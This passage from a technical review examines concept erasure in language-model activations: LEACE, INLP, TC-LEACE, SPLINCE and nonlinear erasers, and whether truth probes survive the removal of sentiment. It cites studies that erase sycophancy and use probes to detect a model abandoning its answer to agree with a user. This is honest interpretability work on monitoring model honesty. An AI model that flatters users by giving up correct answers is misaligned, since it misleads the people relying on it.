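The linear probe lost 0.176, and 73% of that loss (0.128) came from pairs in which only one image had a tube. The formula predicted a loss of 0.146 from those pairs. He and colleagues attribute the overestimate to incomplete erasure on new images. Before erasure, the linear probe detected treated collapsed lungs more easily than untreated ones. After erasure, the treated ones were much harder for it to detect, just as the pleasant true sentences became the hard cases in the worked example.

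The neural network's small loss shows that most of the information about the diagnosis was still in the activations, but in a form that linear probes could no longer use well. The chest-tube probe's AUROC of 0.804 was below the imputation ceiling of 0.886, so comparing the two would not have revealed a problem, yet the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. The theorem applies to any activations, including those of language models, but these effects may differ in size for text.

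### Crossing or reweighting the sentences

The simplest remedy is to fit the eraser on data in which sentiment and truth are uncorrelated. Fan and colleagues make a similar assumption in their model of why LEACE removes confounders from text embeddings, where content and confounder have zero correlation. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026) allows that this assumption may fail. It measures both how much of the confounder remains after erasure and how well the erased embeddings still match related documents, because suppressing the confounder may damage the content.

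A researcher who can't write new sentences can rebalance the existing ones. *Balancing out Bias* (2021) describes two ways to do this when training a classifier. Down-sampling discards examples at random until every combination of labels has as many examples as the rarest one. Reweighting keeps every example and weights each one in inverse proportion to the frequency of its combination. For the sentiment test, the researcher should use the same weights to compute LEACE's averages and covariances and to train the target probe.

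Down-sampling and reweighting both reduce the effective amount of data. If 1,000 sentences divide as in the worked example, the two rare groups have 50 sentences each, so down-sampling keeps only 200 sentences, 50 from each of the four groups. Reweighting gives each rare sentence nine times the weight of a common one. The weighted dataset is then equivalent to about 360 equally weighted sentences, by the usual formula (the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares). That is very few for fitting an eraser to activations with thousands of entries.

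Rebalancing also relies on the rare sentences being typical of their combination of sentiment and label. If nearly all the pleasant but wrong sentences describe practical jokes, reweighting makes the eraser and the probe depend heavily on sentences about practical jokes. Reweighting also can't make up for a combination that never occurs in the data, because there are no examples to reweight.

Some evidence suggests that rebalancing works for text classifiers. *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training* (2022) compared methods for reducing bias in a sentiment classifier whose training data linked sentiment to ethnicity. Both rebalancing methods greatly reduced the bias and tied for the best accuracy on the main task, while INLP reduced bias only a little and had slightly worse accuracy. The paper cites earlier evidence that a classifier trained on balanced data can still be biased.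 Von Klinski and colleagues trained a truth probe on decorrelated data. It was the only truth probe tested whose AUROC never fell below 0.900 on role-play data from three models, although that test involved neither sentiment nor erasure.

A fall in accuracy is more informative when the data are crossed, because correlation between sentiment and truth can't be the cause. Suppose the model represented both labels with a single coordinate, equal to W + Z plus noise. Erasing sentiment would delete that coordinate and reduce the truth probe to chance, even on crossed data.

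### Erasing sentiment within each class

If the data must stay correlated, the eraser can have a different goal. He and colleagues propose task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), which makes the average activations of pleasant and grim sentences equal among true sentences, and separately among false ones. It is a one-step counterpart to the refinement of INLP that trains each pass within one target class. The procedure is:

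1. Compute the covariance between activations and sentiment among true sentences only, c₁, and among false sentences only, c₀.
2. Whiten the activations, using the covariance matrix of the whole dataset.
3. Remove the directions that correspond to c₁ and c₀, of which there are at most two, and reverse the whitening.

TC-LEACE applies the same affine edit to every sentence, so new sentences need no truth label. In the worked example, x₁ doesn't vary with sentiment once we fix the truth label. Both covariances therefore point along x₂, and TC-LEACE maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, 0.64x₁), where 0.64x₁ is the best linear prediction of x₂ from x₁. After this edit, no information about sentiment remains within either truth class, and a refitted truth probe scores 97.7%, even though the eraser was fitted on the correlated data.

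The drawback of TC-LEACE is that a sentiment probe still works on the dataset as a whole. The activations' remaining covariance with sentiment equals γ times their covariance with truth, the amount that imputation alone would produce. The method relies on this remaining association being harmless. In a crossed dataset γ is zero, so TC-LEACE provides both global and within-class guardedness. This makes it useful there too if pleasantness shifts true and false sentences in different directions.

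On the chest X-rays, TC-LEACE reduced the linear probe's loss from 0.176 to 0.042, and the tube was about as detectable within each diagnosis as after LEACE (0.767 against 0.771). On the face photographs, the loss from pairs that differed in the erased attribute fell by about half on average, but the improvement didn't pass the planned significance test after correction for multiple tests. Almost all of the improvement came from the most strongly associated third of the attribute pairs. In the most weakly associated third, TC-LEACE was slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it can remove two directions instead of one.

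TC-LEACE also needs enough examples in the rarest group. Among X-rays without a collapsed lung, only about 100 images with a tube were available to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions. On X-rays without a collapsed lung, a linear probe for the tube scored 0.651 after TC-LEACE and 0.608 after LEACE. A moral dataset with only 50 pleasant but wrong sentences would have the same problem.

TC-LEACE uses the truth labels to divide the sentences, but this does not guarantee that a truth probe will succeed afterwards. Suppose the model encodes sentiment in x₂ and has no information about truth, so that x₁ is pure noise. A truth probe on the correlated dataset would reach about 88% accuracy by using sentiment. After TC-LEACE removes x₂, a refitted probe would fall to chance.

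### Why preserving the target can't show that it survives

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLINCE, which makes the activations' covariance with the unwanted label zero and also keeps their covariance with the target unchanged. Of all edits that meet both conditions, SPLINCE changes the activations the least. It requires only that the two covariances don't point in the same direction.

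In the worked example, the activations have a covariance of (1, 0.8) with truth. SPLINCE produces

x′ = (1, 0.8) × (x₁ − 0.8x₂)/0.36,

which has a covariance of zero with sentiment and still has a covariance of (1, 0.8) with truth. But x₁ − 0.8x₂ is the same combination that LEACE leaves. SPLINCE has stretched it to restore the covariance, and this stretches the noise too, from a standard deviation of 0.5 in the first coordinate to 1.8. A refitted truth probe scores 66%, exactly as after LEACE.

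Holstege and colleagues prove that, without regularisation, this equality holds for any two erasers that remove the same direction, as SPLINCE and LEACE do for a two-class sentiment label. On the chest X-rays, He and colleagues found that refitted linear probes differed by at most 0.009 AUROC between the two methods. Their theorem also applies to SPLINCE, which keeps the linear truth signal and so must leave sentiment within the classes when the labels are correlated.

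SPLINCE can help when a classifier must still work after the activations are edited. Regularised probes can benefit because SPLINCE leaves a larger target signal. Holstege and colleagues report better results than other erasers on Bias in Bios, a benchmark for removing gender from short biographies while still predicting the person's profession.

However, the preserved covariance is not evidence that truth survives the removal of sentiment, because SPLINCE would preserve it whether or not the model represents truth. Suppose we fit SPLINCE on 1,000 sentences, using the model in which x₁ is pure noise. Removing sentiment leaves only an accidental covariance of about 0.01 between x₁ and truth. SPLINCE would amplify the noise roughly 80-fold to restore the covariance with truth to its original value of about 0.8. The truth signal would look fully intact on the fitting sentences, but a probe would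 do no better than chance on new ones. SPLINCE would preserve even an accidental covariance with shuffled truth labels.

Accuracy on new sentences is a fairer measure, but using SPLINCE instead of LEACE adds nothing to it. The probes refitted after the two methods are identical without regularisation. If the probes are regularised, a higher score after SPLINCE may only reflect the enlarged target signal. The main result should therefore come from an eraser that isn't designed to preserve truth, fitted on sentences in which truth and sentiment are uncorrelated.

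## Testing for sentiment that only a nonlinear probe can find

Linear erasure gives pleasant and grim sentences the same average activation but leaves every other difference between them in place. The activations for one kind of sentence may still be more spread out, the two kinds may form different clusters, or two coordinates may rise together in pleasant sentences and move in opposite directions in grim ones. A linear probe trained in the usual way can't use these differences to detect sentiment, but a nonlinear probe can. Its success shows that sentiment is still in the activations. It doesn't show that the model has mixed sentiment up with truth, because very different activations can produce the same leakage.

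### Two kinds of activation with the same symptoms

In a crossed dataset, let T be 1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones, and let S be 1 for pleasant sentences and −1 for grim ones. Suppose each activation has three coordinates, two of which are T and S.

In the product case, the extra coordinate is T × S. In the variance case, it is 3 or −3 for pleasant sentences and 1 or −1 for grim ones, with both signs equally likely whether or not the sentence is true. The extra coordinate averages zero for pleasant and grim sentences alike, so LEACE deletes S and changes nothing else:

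| Sentence | Product case after LEACE | Variance case after LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| True, pleasant | (1, 1) | (1, 3) or (1, −3) |
| True, grim | (1, −1) | (1, 1) or (1, −1) |
| False, pleasant | (−1, −1) | (−1, 3) or (−1, −3) |
| False, grim | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) or (−1, −1) |

The usual measurements give the same results in both cases. A refitted truth probe and a nonlinear sentiment probe are both perfect, while logistic regression for sentiment learns only a constant guess. In the product case, the nonlinear probe multiplies the two numbers, since T × (T × S) = S. In the variance case, it only tests whether the second number is more than 2 away from zero, without using truth.

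The variance case could easily arise in a real model. If sad and angry sentences lie at opposite ends of some coordinate and pleasant sentences lie in between, the sad and angry sentences together can have the same average as the pleasant ones but a much larger spread.

We can't distinguish the cases by the size of the leakage either. In the product case, with normal noise of standard deviation 0.5 on both coordinates, the best nonlinear probe is 95.6% accurate. In the variance case, if the extra coordinate is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 for one sentiment and 1 for the other, the best probe is about 74% accurate. Several such coordinates would make it more accurate.

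### Comparing probes trained on true and on false sentences

Training one linear sentiment probe on true sentences and another on false sentences distinguishes the product case from the variance case. In the product case, both probes classify sentiment perfectly, but their weights on the second number have opposite signs, because a high value indicates a pleasant sentence among the true ones and a grim sentence among the false ones. In the variance case, both probes perform at chance.

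The opposite signs follow from the erasure. Let d_T be the average activation of pleasant true sentences minus that of grim true sentences, and let d_F be the same difference for false sentences. In a crossed dataset, the overall difference between pleasant and grim sentences is (d_T + d_F)/2. LEACE makes this difference zero, so d_F = −d_T.

On the sentences used to fit LEACE, the two differences are exactly opposite even if both are pure noise, so their opposite signs are not evidence of a real effect. The test therefore needs sentences that were not used to fit LEACE, and each probe must first score above chance on held-out sentences from its own class. The researcher can then apply the probe trained on true sentences to the false ones, which is more reliable than comparing thousands of noisy weights. An AUROC well below 0.5 means that sentiment runs in opposite directions in the two classes.

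| Linear probe on all sentences | Linear probes within each truth class | Likely source of nonlinear leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Above chance, opposite directions | Interaction between truth and sentiment |
| Chance | Above chance, same direction | Correlated labels, as in the previous section |
| Chance | Chance | Variance, clusters or another nonlinear difference |
| Above chance | Above chance, same direction | Incomplete linear erasure |

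Real activations may combine several of these patterns. A nonlinear probe trained only on true sentences can help distinguish them. If the probe also detects sentiment in false sentences, at least part of the leakage doesn't depend on truth.

Opposite directions can also come from the choice of sentences. In the earlier table about diseases, smallpox appears in the true pleasant sentence and the false grim one, the two sentences with T × S = 1. Malaria appears in the other two. Any activation that records which disease a sentence mentions therefore contains T × S, even in a model that doesn't represent truth.

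Adding more topics of the same design may not help, because each set would pair a solved problem with a continuing one, and a general feature for "solved" would equal the product of truth and sentiment. Sets in which one topic fills all four combinations of truth and sentiment are better. For malaria, these could be "Drugs can cure malaria" (true, pleasant), "Malaria kills many young children" (true, grim), "Malaria no longer exists" (false, pleasant) and "Malaria kills everyone it infects" (false, grim). If opposite directions persist across such sets, an interaction between truth and sentiment becomes the more likely explanation. Product features also turn up in unsupervised searches for truth, which the next section covers.

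### Running the nonlinear audit

No single kind of probe finds every nonlinear pattern, so an audit should use at least three. One is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a small neural network. Another is a kernel SVM, which scores a sentence by its similarity to selected training sentences. A third is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a sentence the most common label among the training sentences closest to it.

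The choice of nonlinear probe can affect how much erased information the test finds. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) erased dialect (African-American or Standard American English), a proxy for the author's race, from activations of tweets. On one dataset, where always guessing the more common dialect gives 50.1% accuracy, an MLP recovered dialect with only 52.9% accuracy, while a kernel SVM reached 56.0% and nearest neighbours 57.3%. On another set of tweets, the MLP was the most accurate of the three, though only one point above the majority rate.

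Each probe also needs tuning on validation data, because an untuned probe can miss sentiment that remains and make the erasure look successful. Pont and Garth (2026) used validation data to choose the MLP's depth, learning rate and training time in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*.

A nonlinear probe can miss information that is present, as probably happened to Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) in *MANCE*. After they applied LEACE to Gemma-3-12B, their MLP predicted gender with 53.9% accuracy, exactly the majority rate. They then removed two more directions from the same activations, and a new MLP scored 60.6%. Removing directions can't add information about gender, so the first MLP probably missed information that was there. A score exactly equal to the majority rate is a reason to check whether the probe has only learned to guess the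 more common class. Another check is to add an artificial product or variance signal to the activations and confirm that the probe can find it.

On a crossed dataset, the majority rate is 50%, both overall and within each truth class. On other data, researchers should report the majority rate or use balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on pleasant and grim sentences.

Small samples can hide a great deal. Simai and colleagues tested their erased activations with a permutation test, which asks whether the activations depend on the real labels more strongly than on shuffled ones. They ran it on 20 separate samples of each size:

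| Samples in which the test detected dialect | 1,000 tweets | 2,000 tweets | 5,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| After erasure, first dataset | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| After erasure, second dataset | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

The test should give a false positive in about 1 sample in 20, so the results for 5,000 tweets show that some sentiment information remained. A researcher with 1,000 tweets would have concluded that none was left.

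Reducing the activations to fewer dimensions makes nonlinear probes easier to train. Pont and Garth kept the 128 directions of greatest variance. But the probes then can't detect sentiment in the discarded directions, so a failure to find sentiment applies only to the directions that were kept.

### How much LEACE and INLP leave behind

Nobody has published this audit with sentiment as the erased attribute and truth as the target. The main recent benchmarks erase gender, dialect, sycophancy, safety labels or image attributes, and several treat sentiment as the information to keep. They show how much of an erased attribute linear methods can leave behind, but not how much sentiment would remain.

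Avitan and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with 119 settings. Eighty involve attributes of face photographs, and the other 39 combine 13 language models with three concepts: sycophancy, gender in short biographies, and whether a response is safe. They took activations from the middle layer and trained a new MLP after each erasure. In the language settings, the MLP's accuracy averaged 18.6 points above the majority rate after LEACE and 13.6 points above it after INLP. In the photograph settings, it was 4 to 7 points above the majority rate after either method.

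They then looked for a difference in spread. Their extra step, CovMatch, computes the covariance matrix of the activations separately for the two classes, subtracts one from the other, and removes the two directions in which the matrices differ most:

| MLP accuracy, average of 13 models | Majority rate | After LEACE | After LEACE and CovMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 56.0% | 69.3% | 56.3% |
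| Gender | 53.9% | 74.3% | 68.7% |
| Safety | 51.0% | 73.2% | 62.5% |

In Mistral-7B, accuracy for sycophancy fell from 92.0% to 55.1%, the majority rate for that model. So two directions seem to account for nearly all the sycophancy that the MLP could find after LEACE, although some of these scores may come from probes that failed to train. For gender and safety, much of the leakage is more complicated than two directions can capture.

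It would be easy to read the sycophancy result as a real instance of the variance case, but the product case gives the same result. In the earlier table, the covariance matrices for the product case are

[[1, 1], [1, 1]] for pleasant sentences and [[1, −1], [−1, 1]] for grim ones.

Each coordinate has the same variance in both classes, but the two coordinates are positively correlated in pleasant sentences and negatively correlated in grim ones. The covariance matrices differ along (1, 1) and (1, −1), so CovMatch would remove both directions and the nonlinear probe would fall to chance. Only the within-class probes can distinguish the cases, and Avitan and colleagues did not report any.

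Pont and Garth did train probes within each class of the target, alongside nonlinear ones. They erased the background from bird photographs, gender from biographies of surgeons and nurses, dialect from tweets, and mentions of gender or sexual orientation from online comments. Their scale runs from 0 for chance to 100 for perfect prediction, and they kept only erasures that left an ordinary linear probe below 10:

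| Leakage score | Background | Gender | Dialect | Identity mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, before erasure | 80 | 99 | 56 | 43 |
| MLP, after LEACE | 75 | 98 | 55 | 36 |
| MLP, after INLP | 71 | 94 | 53 | 31 |
| Linear within each class, after LEACE | 72 | 95 | 38 | 33 |
| Linear within each class, after INLP | 61 | 78 | 34 | 30 |

LEACE made almost no difference to the MLP's ability to find gender or dialect. The high within-class scores could come from an interaction like the product case or from the correlation between the target and the erased concept, which agreed on 88% to 95% of the training examples. Correlation that strong produces within-class leakage by itself. Pont and Garth combined the two within-class accuracies and did not compare the probes' directions, so the scores don't show which explanation is right.

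Another of their results shows that one measurement can fall without the other. Before applying LEACE to the comments, they trained a transformation that reduces the damage erasing identity mentions does to toxicity prediction. The within-class score then fell from 33 to 10, while the MLP's score barely changed, from 36 to 38. Most of what the MLP found was therefore no longer a difference between averages within the classes. This looks more like the variance case in the earlier examples.

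### How nonlinear erasers work

LEACE equalises the average of each coordinate across pleasant and grim sentences. Most nonlinear erasers also equalise the averages of many functions of the coordinates. In the product case, the product of the two coordinates averages 1 for pleasant sentences and −1 for grim ones. In the variance case, the square of the second coordinate has averages of 9 and 1. A kernel, a function that measures how similar two activations are, lets an eraser compare a huge number of such averages without calculating each one.

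Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, use a kernel k to measure the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the classes:

MMD² = average k(pleasant, pleasant) + average k(grim, grim) − 2 × average k(pleasant, grim).

LEOPARD searches for a projection that makes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the two classes small. With the Gaussian kernel it uses, the MMD is zero only if the two classes have identical distributions. Because the edit is a projection, LEOPARD can remove nonlinear leakage only by deleting whole directions, and the researcher decides how many to keep.

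The number of deleted directions can be large. One version applied LEACE to BERT activations of biographies and then kept 150 of the 768 dimensions. An MLP's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 99.4% to 55.9%, close to the majority rate of 53.5%, while accuracy for profession fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. With 50 dimensions, both accuracies were 54.1%. Erasing dialect from tweets reduced accuracy for dialect to 57.2%, where chance is 50%, and accuracy for sentiment from 75.8% to 70.2%.

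An alternative is to let the edit itself be nonlinear. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, train a neural network to minimise the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which they estimate as

HSIC = trace(KHLH)/n².

K contains the similarity of every pair of activations, L contains the similarity of their labels, and H subtracts the averages. HSIC is large when sentences with the same label tend to have similar activations. With suitable kernels, its true value is zero only if activations and labels are independent.

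A simpler approach is to compute nonlinear features of the activations and apply linear erasure to them. Akbari and colleagues explain that this stops linear probes on those features, but that a probe combining them in another nonlinear way may still succeed.

Obliviator alternates between two steps. It first trains the network to lower the HSIC between its output and the unwanted label, while keeping the HSIC high with the original activations and, optionally, with the target label. It then selects functions of that output that keep the useful information and have no covariance with the unwanted label, and uses them as input to the next round. On gender and dialect, Obliviator brought nonlinear probes close to chance, while the best earlier methods stopped 8 to 14 points short.

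Simai and colleagues use a conditional autoencoder. An encoder turns the activation x into a code z, and a decoder tries to rebuild x from z together with the erased label c. Training minimises

average ‖x − decoder(z, c)‖² + λ × HSIC(z, c).

The decoder receives the label separately, so z doesn't have to contain it. The reconstruction term favors keeping everything else in z, and λ sets the strength of the erasure. On biographies, the method reduced gender accuracy to about 56% and kept profession accuracy at about 74%. At a similar level of erasure, Obliviator kept profession accuracy at 61% when it used profession labels and 56% when it didn't.

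MANCE, the method of Avitan and colleagues, changes each activation separately. It trains an MLP to detect the unwanted concept and calculates which small change to an activation would most alter the MLP's output. It then applies only the part of that change that lies along directions in which similar, unedited activations vary. This is meant to keep edited activations similar to those the model would normally compute. It repeats this process 60 times, retraining the MLP every eighth time.

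The full version starts with LEACE and CovMatch. In the 39 language settings, Avitan and colleagues let accuracy fall by at most 5 points on a second label, such as profession when they erased gender. Within that limit, average leakage was 0.0 points for their method and 4.0 for Obliviator. Their method's average was 10.0 when they removed its restriction on direction. These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because the team chose the best step of each erasure using the same test data they reported on, and the MLP that measured leakage was smaller than the one inside the eraser and was trained for a quarter as many steps.

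### Why stronger erasure can destroy the target

If the audit finds leakage, using a nonlinear eraser creates a new problem for the sentiment test, as the product case shows.

The original activation is (T, S, T × S), where T is truth and S is sentiment. Removing S doesn't make the activation fully independent of sentiment, because sentiment can still be computed from T and T × S together. The eraser must also remove one of these, and it can remove either because each is independent of sentiment by itself. If it removes T, a refitted truth probe performs at chance, even though truth had its own coordinate and the truth and sentiment labels were uncorrelated.

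Nothing in the autoencoder's objective prevents this. If the code is T × S, the decoder can multiply it by the sentiment label to recover T, so the reconstruction is perfect. Simai and colleagues prove that a code that is independent of the label and allows perfect reconstruction keeps as much information about the activation as any code independent of the label can. The proof still holds here, but recovering truth from the code requires the sentiment label, which a truth probe isn't given.

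Their guarantee for steering, where the decoder receives a different label, needs an extra assumption that rules out such swaps. In this example, a dataset with equal numbers of true and false sentences violates that assumption. If 60% of the sentences were true, T × S would be 1 for 60% of pleasant sentences and 40% of grim ones. T × S would then depend on sentiment, so the eraser could safely keep only T. The balance that makes a crossed dataset useful for linear erasure therefore allows a nonlinear eraser to discard truth.

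CovMatch does worse in this example. It removes both (1, 1) and (1, −1), which leaves nothing in either coordinate. This erases truth, even though deleting T × S alone would have kept it.

Erasing sentiment causes a different kind of loss when the target helps determine sentiment. Simai and colleagues simulated this with three independent quantities and a four-valued concept that depended on only one of them, varying the strength of that dependence from zero to complete. After erasure, predictions of the concept stayed close to chance at every strength, and the two unrelated quantities remained almost perfectly predictable. The related quantity became steadily harder to predict as the dependence grew. When the dependence is complete, the concept's value shows which quarter of the distribution the quantity falls in, so an eraser has to remove that information and can keep at most the quantity's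 position within the quarter.

Moral sentences probably resemble the data in this simulation, because harm makes an act both unpleasant and wrong. A moral probe would therefore lose accuracy after such an erasure even if it had never used the sentence's tone.

Topic can link sentiment to content in the same way. In another experiment, Simai and colleagues sorted prompts into 20 topics and found that topic alone predicted whether a prompt was toxic with 71.4% accuracy, against 50% by chance. Reducing the prediction of toxicity to chance would therefore require removing some information about topic. The same is likely true of sentiment, since sentences about malaria are more often grim than sentences about holidays. A truth probe may need information about topic to work on new statements, so removing that information could cause part of its drop in accuracy.

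Giving the eraser truth labels, as the supervised version of Obliviator would allow, could prevent it from discarding T. But the eraser would then be trained to preserve what the researcher wants to measure, and a nonlinear eraser can make the target easier to read than it was before. Pont and Garth trained a nonlinear eraser to remove gender from the biographies of surgeons and nurses while preserving profession. They divided the biographies into four groups, one for each combination of gender and profession. A linear probe for profession scored 78.8% on its worst group before erasure and 86.5% afterwards.

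For these reasons, researchers should use linear erasure for the main measure of how much truth-probe accuracy remains, and report alongside it how well a nonlinear probe can still detect sentiment. They can take a second measurement with a nonlinear eraser if they compare the truth probe trained after erasure with a nonlinear one trained before it. If the eraser never used truth labels and truth remains predictable on new sentences, the activations contain truth information that doesn't depend on the sentiment the eraser removed. A fall to chance is much harder to interpret, because it could mean that the original probe relied on sentiment, that truth and sentiment interact, or that the eraser removed content needed to recognise either.

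## How much truth information survives

No published study appears to have erased sentiment from a model's activations and then retrained a truth probe on them. Radwan and colleagues removed a valence axis, but a retrained probe could still recover nearly all of the sentiment, so testing for truth afterwards would have shown little. The evidence is therefore indirect. In the closest study, researchers erased one kind of truth and looked for the others. Less direct evidence comes from comparisons of truth with sentiment that involve no erasure, and from experiments that remove something other than sentiment. These results suggest that most truth information would survive in a crossed dataset of simple facts.

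### Erasing one kind of truth and looking for another

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, collected true and false statements of five kinds: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. They ran the statements through Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, averaged the layer 33 activations over each statement, and trained a logistic regression probe for each kind. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind, and most worked well on the others too. The definitional probe, for example, scored 0.99 on empirical statements.

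A model may not have a single truth direction even when probes transfer between kinds of truth with a score of 0.99. Ying and colleagues used LEACE to erase one kind of truth, then retrained all the probes. The probe for the erased kind fell to an AUROC of about 0.5, but the probes for the other kinds did about as well as before. So even if a probe for one label predicts another label almost perfectly, the second label can survive when the first is erased. Truth could survive the erasure of sentiment in the same way.

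The erasure affected how well the retrained probes transferred. A probe could keep perfect accuracy on the kind of statement it was trained on, yet transfer to only some other kinds. A truth probe refitted after sentiment erasure could likewise score well on held-out sentences from its own dataset but fail on new topics, so its accuracy should be measured on both.

This study's method can be used for the sentiment test, but its results can't be used to predict the outcome. Each statement in the study belongs to only one kind of truth, so the erased and surviving labels never apply to the same sentence and can't be correlated. Truth and sentiment can be correlated because both apply to every sentence. Most of the study's statements also have little sentiment, such as those about the number of sides of a triangle.

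Ying and colleagues also developed stratified INLP, which sorts truth directions by how widely they apply. They trained one probe on all their datasets together, including several that involve lying, removed its direction, and repeated the process. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical claims to 100% on a model's statements about insider trading. They then removed directions shared by smaller groups of datasets, for a total of 14 according to the main text and 22 according to the appendix. Finally, they trained probes on each dataset separately. Most of the resulting directions still worked on their own dataset but were near chance on the others.

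The same method could test whether some truth information is tied to sentiment, using pleasant and grim sentences instead of different datasets. A researcher would first remove the truth directions that work for both, then train a new truth probe on pleasant sentences only. If the probe works on new pleasant sentences but not on grim ones, the model has a truth signal specific to pleasant sentences. This difference could be missed if accuracy is measured only over the whole dataset.

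### Predicting survival from the probes before erasure

Ying and colleagues compared their probes with a measure called Mahalanobis cosine similarity. For a truth probe with weights w_T, a sentiment probe with weights w_S and activations with covariance matrix Σ, it is

ρ = w_TᵀΣw_S / √(w_TᵀΣw_T × w_SᵀΣw_S).

This measure is the correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the same sentences. It predicted how well the truth probes would transfer, explaining 98% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

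The same quantity gives an exact result for sentiment erasure if both probes are least-squares regressions fitted to the same sentences. Let R²_T be the share of the variance in the truth labels that the truth probe explains. After LEACE, a refitted truth probe explains

R²_T × (1 − ρ²).

This is because LEACE leaves only linear scores that are uncorrelated with the sentiment label. These scores are also uncorrelated with the sentiment probe's predictions, because a regression's errors are uncorrelated with every linear score. The refitted truth probe therefore keeps only the part of the original truth probe's predictions that is uncorrelated with the sentiment probe's predictions, which is a fraction 1 − ρ² of their variance. In the earlier example, where the labels have a correlation of 0.8, ρ is 0.89, so only 20% of the explained variance remains.

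In a crossed dataset, ρ can't be large if both probes are good. The labels themselves are uncorrelated, so the two sets of predictions can be correlated only as far as the probes' errors are, and small errors can't produce a large correlation. If R²_S is the sentiment probe's share of explained variance, then

ρ² ≤ (1 − R²_T)(1 − R²_S) / (R²_T R²_S).

When both probes have the same R², this gives the following guarantees:

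| R² of each probe before erasure | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest share of the truth probe's R² that can remain | 0% | 56% | 82% | 94% | 99% |

Linear information about truth can disappear completely only if R²_T and R²_S add up to 1 or less. This condition holds, for example, when the model stores truth and sentiment as a single sum, because each label then explains at most half of the sum's variance.

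The guarantee is weaker for realistic probes than in the right-hand columns. Suppose a truth probe has an AUROC of 0.99 and a sentiment probe has an AUROC of 0.909, which Radwan and colleagues measured on film reviews. If the scores are normally distributed, these correspond to R² values of about 0.73 and 0.47. At least 58% of the truth probe's R² must remain, so its AUROC could not fall below about 0.89. Both R² values need to come from held-out sentences.

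On crossed data, if linear probes predict both labels well before erasure, the result of erasure is largely determined. The result is hard to predict only when a linear probe has trouble finding one of the labels.

### The axis shared by "good" and "true"

The best-known evidence that sentiment and truth overlap is Lu and colleagues' valence-assent axis, the direction along which activations varied most at the last token of their value prompts. The axis had a correlation of 0.964 with word valence and 0.995 with truth in claims about alphabetical order.

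Despite those correlations, truth and sentiment do not appear to share a single direction, so erasing sentiment need not erase truth. In the supplement, the shared axis has a similarity of only 0.556 with the valence axis and 0.640 with the truth axis. Across the eight models tested, the similarities range from 0.327 to 0.684 for valence and from 0.382 to 0.804 for truth.

Both sets of numbers can be right, as a short example shows. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 when the model accepts a claim and −1 when it rejects it, and the second varies only slightly, with a standard deviation of 0.08. The axes (1, 0) and (0.64, 0.77) have a cosine of 0.64, but positions along them correlate at 0.995 because nearly all the variation is in the first number. Erasing the first number leaves the second intact, but we can't tell from the cosine or the correlation whether the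 second contains information about truth.

The lower similarities don't prove separation either. In Ying and colleagues' data, the ordinary cosine between truth probes was close to zero for most pairs of datasets, including pairs where the probes transferred almost perfectly. Lu and colleagues didn't compare the valence and truth axes directly. The two axes' similarities to a third axis, 0.556 and 0.640, are compatible with any similarity between valence and truth from −0.28 to 0.99.

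It is also unclear what the axis represents, because every activation was taken just before the model gave a verdict. The model had to choose between support and oppose, positive and negative, or right and wrong, so the axis could represent approval or a general tendency to say yes. It probably doesn't represent one particular answer word, since some tasks used letters as answers (A for support, M for positive). Moving the activations along the axis also changed how the model classified the sentiment of news headlines, even though that task used different answer letters from those used to find the axis.

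When a model makes mistakes on the alphabetical task, we can test whether the shared axis tracks the model's answers or the truth. Gemma-2-9B answered correctly only 51% of the time. Positions along the axis predicted its own answers with an AUROC of 1.000 but the correct answers with an AUROC of 0.706. The axis tracked the model's answers better than the truth in seven of the eight models. The exception was the largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, with an AUROC of 0.938 for its own answers and 0.999 for the truth.

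A model can also represent truth at the position where it answers without using it to choose the answer. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six base models with versions trained further to act as assistants. He asked them whether statements with and without negation were true, and trained probes at the last position of the prompt, where Lu and colleagues also measured their axis. The probes recovered truth almost perfectly in every model, but several base models did not use this information in their answers. Further training mostly corrected the answers. Erasing an approval direction at that position might therefore change a model's answer while leaving truth available to a refitted probe.

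All eight of Lu and colleagues' models had this kind of further training, which can change how truth relates to approval. Ying and colleagues trained probes on factual, logical and fictional statements, then tested whether the probes could detect a model giving up its own answer to agree with a user. In Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.74 before further training, and 0.59 and 0.62 after. A sentiment test on an assistant model may therefore not predict the result for its base model.

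### When true and false change places

In an informal experiment posted on a blog, sentiment does carry the truth signal. The experiment used transcripts from the Miami University Deception Detection Database, in which 80 people each gave a truthful and a false account of someone they liked and of someone they disliked. The data therefore contain sincere praise, fake praise, sincere criticism and fake criticism in nearly equal numbers.

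The blogger trained one probe on the positive accounts and another on the negative ones, with activations from the middle layer of the language model Ministral-3-8B. Together they classified 238 of 318 accounts correctly, or 75%. But when the blogger trained a probe on positive accounts and tested it on negative ones, or the reverse, it did significantly worse than chance. The four groups seemed to lie along one line in order of positivity:

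| Sincere praise | Fake praise | Fake criticism | Sincere criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| most positive | positive | negative | most negative |

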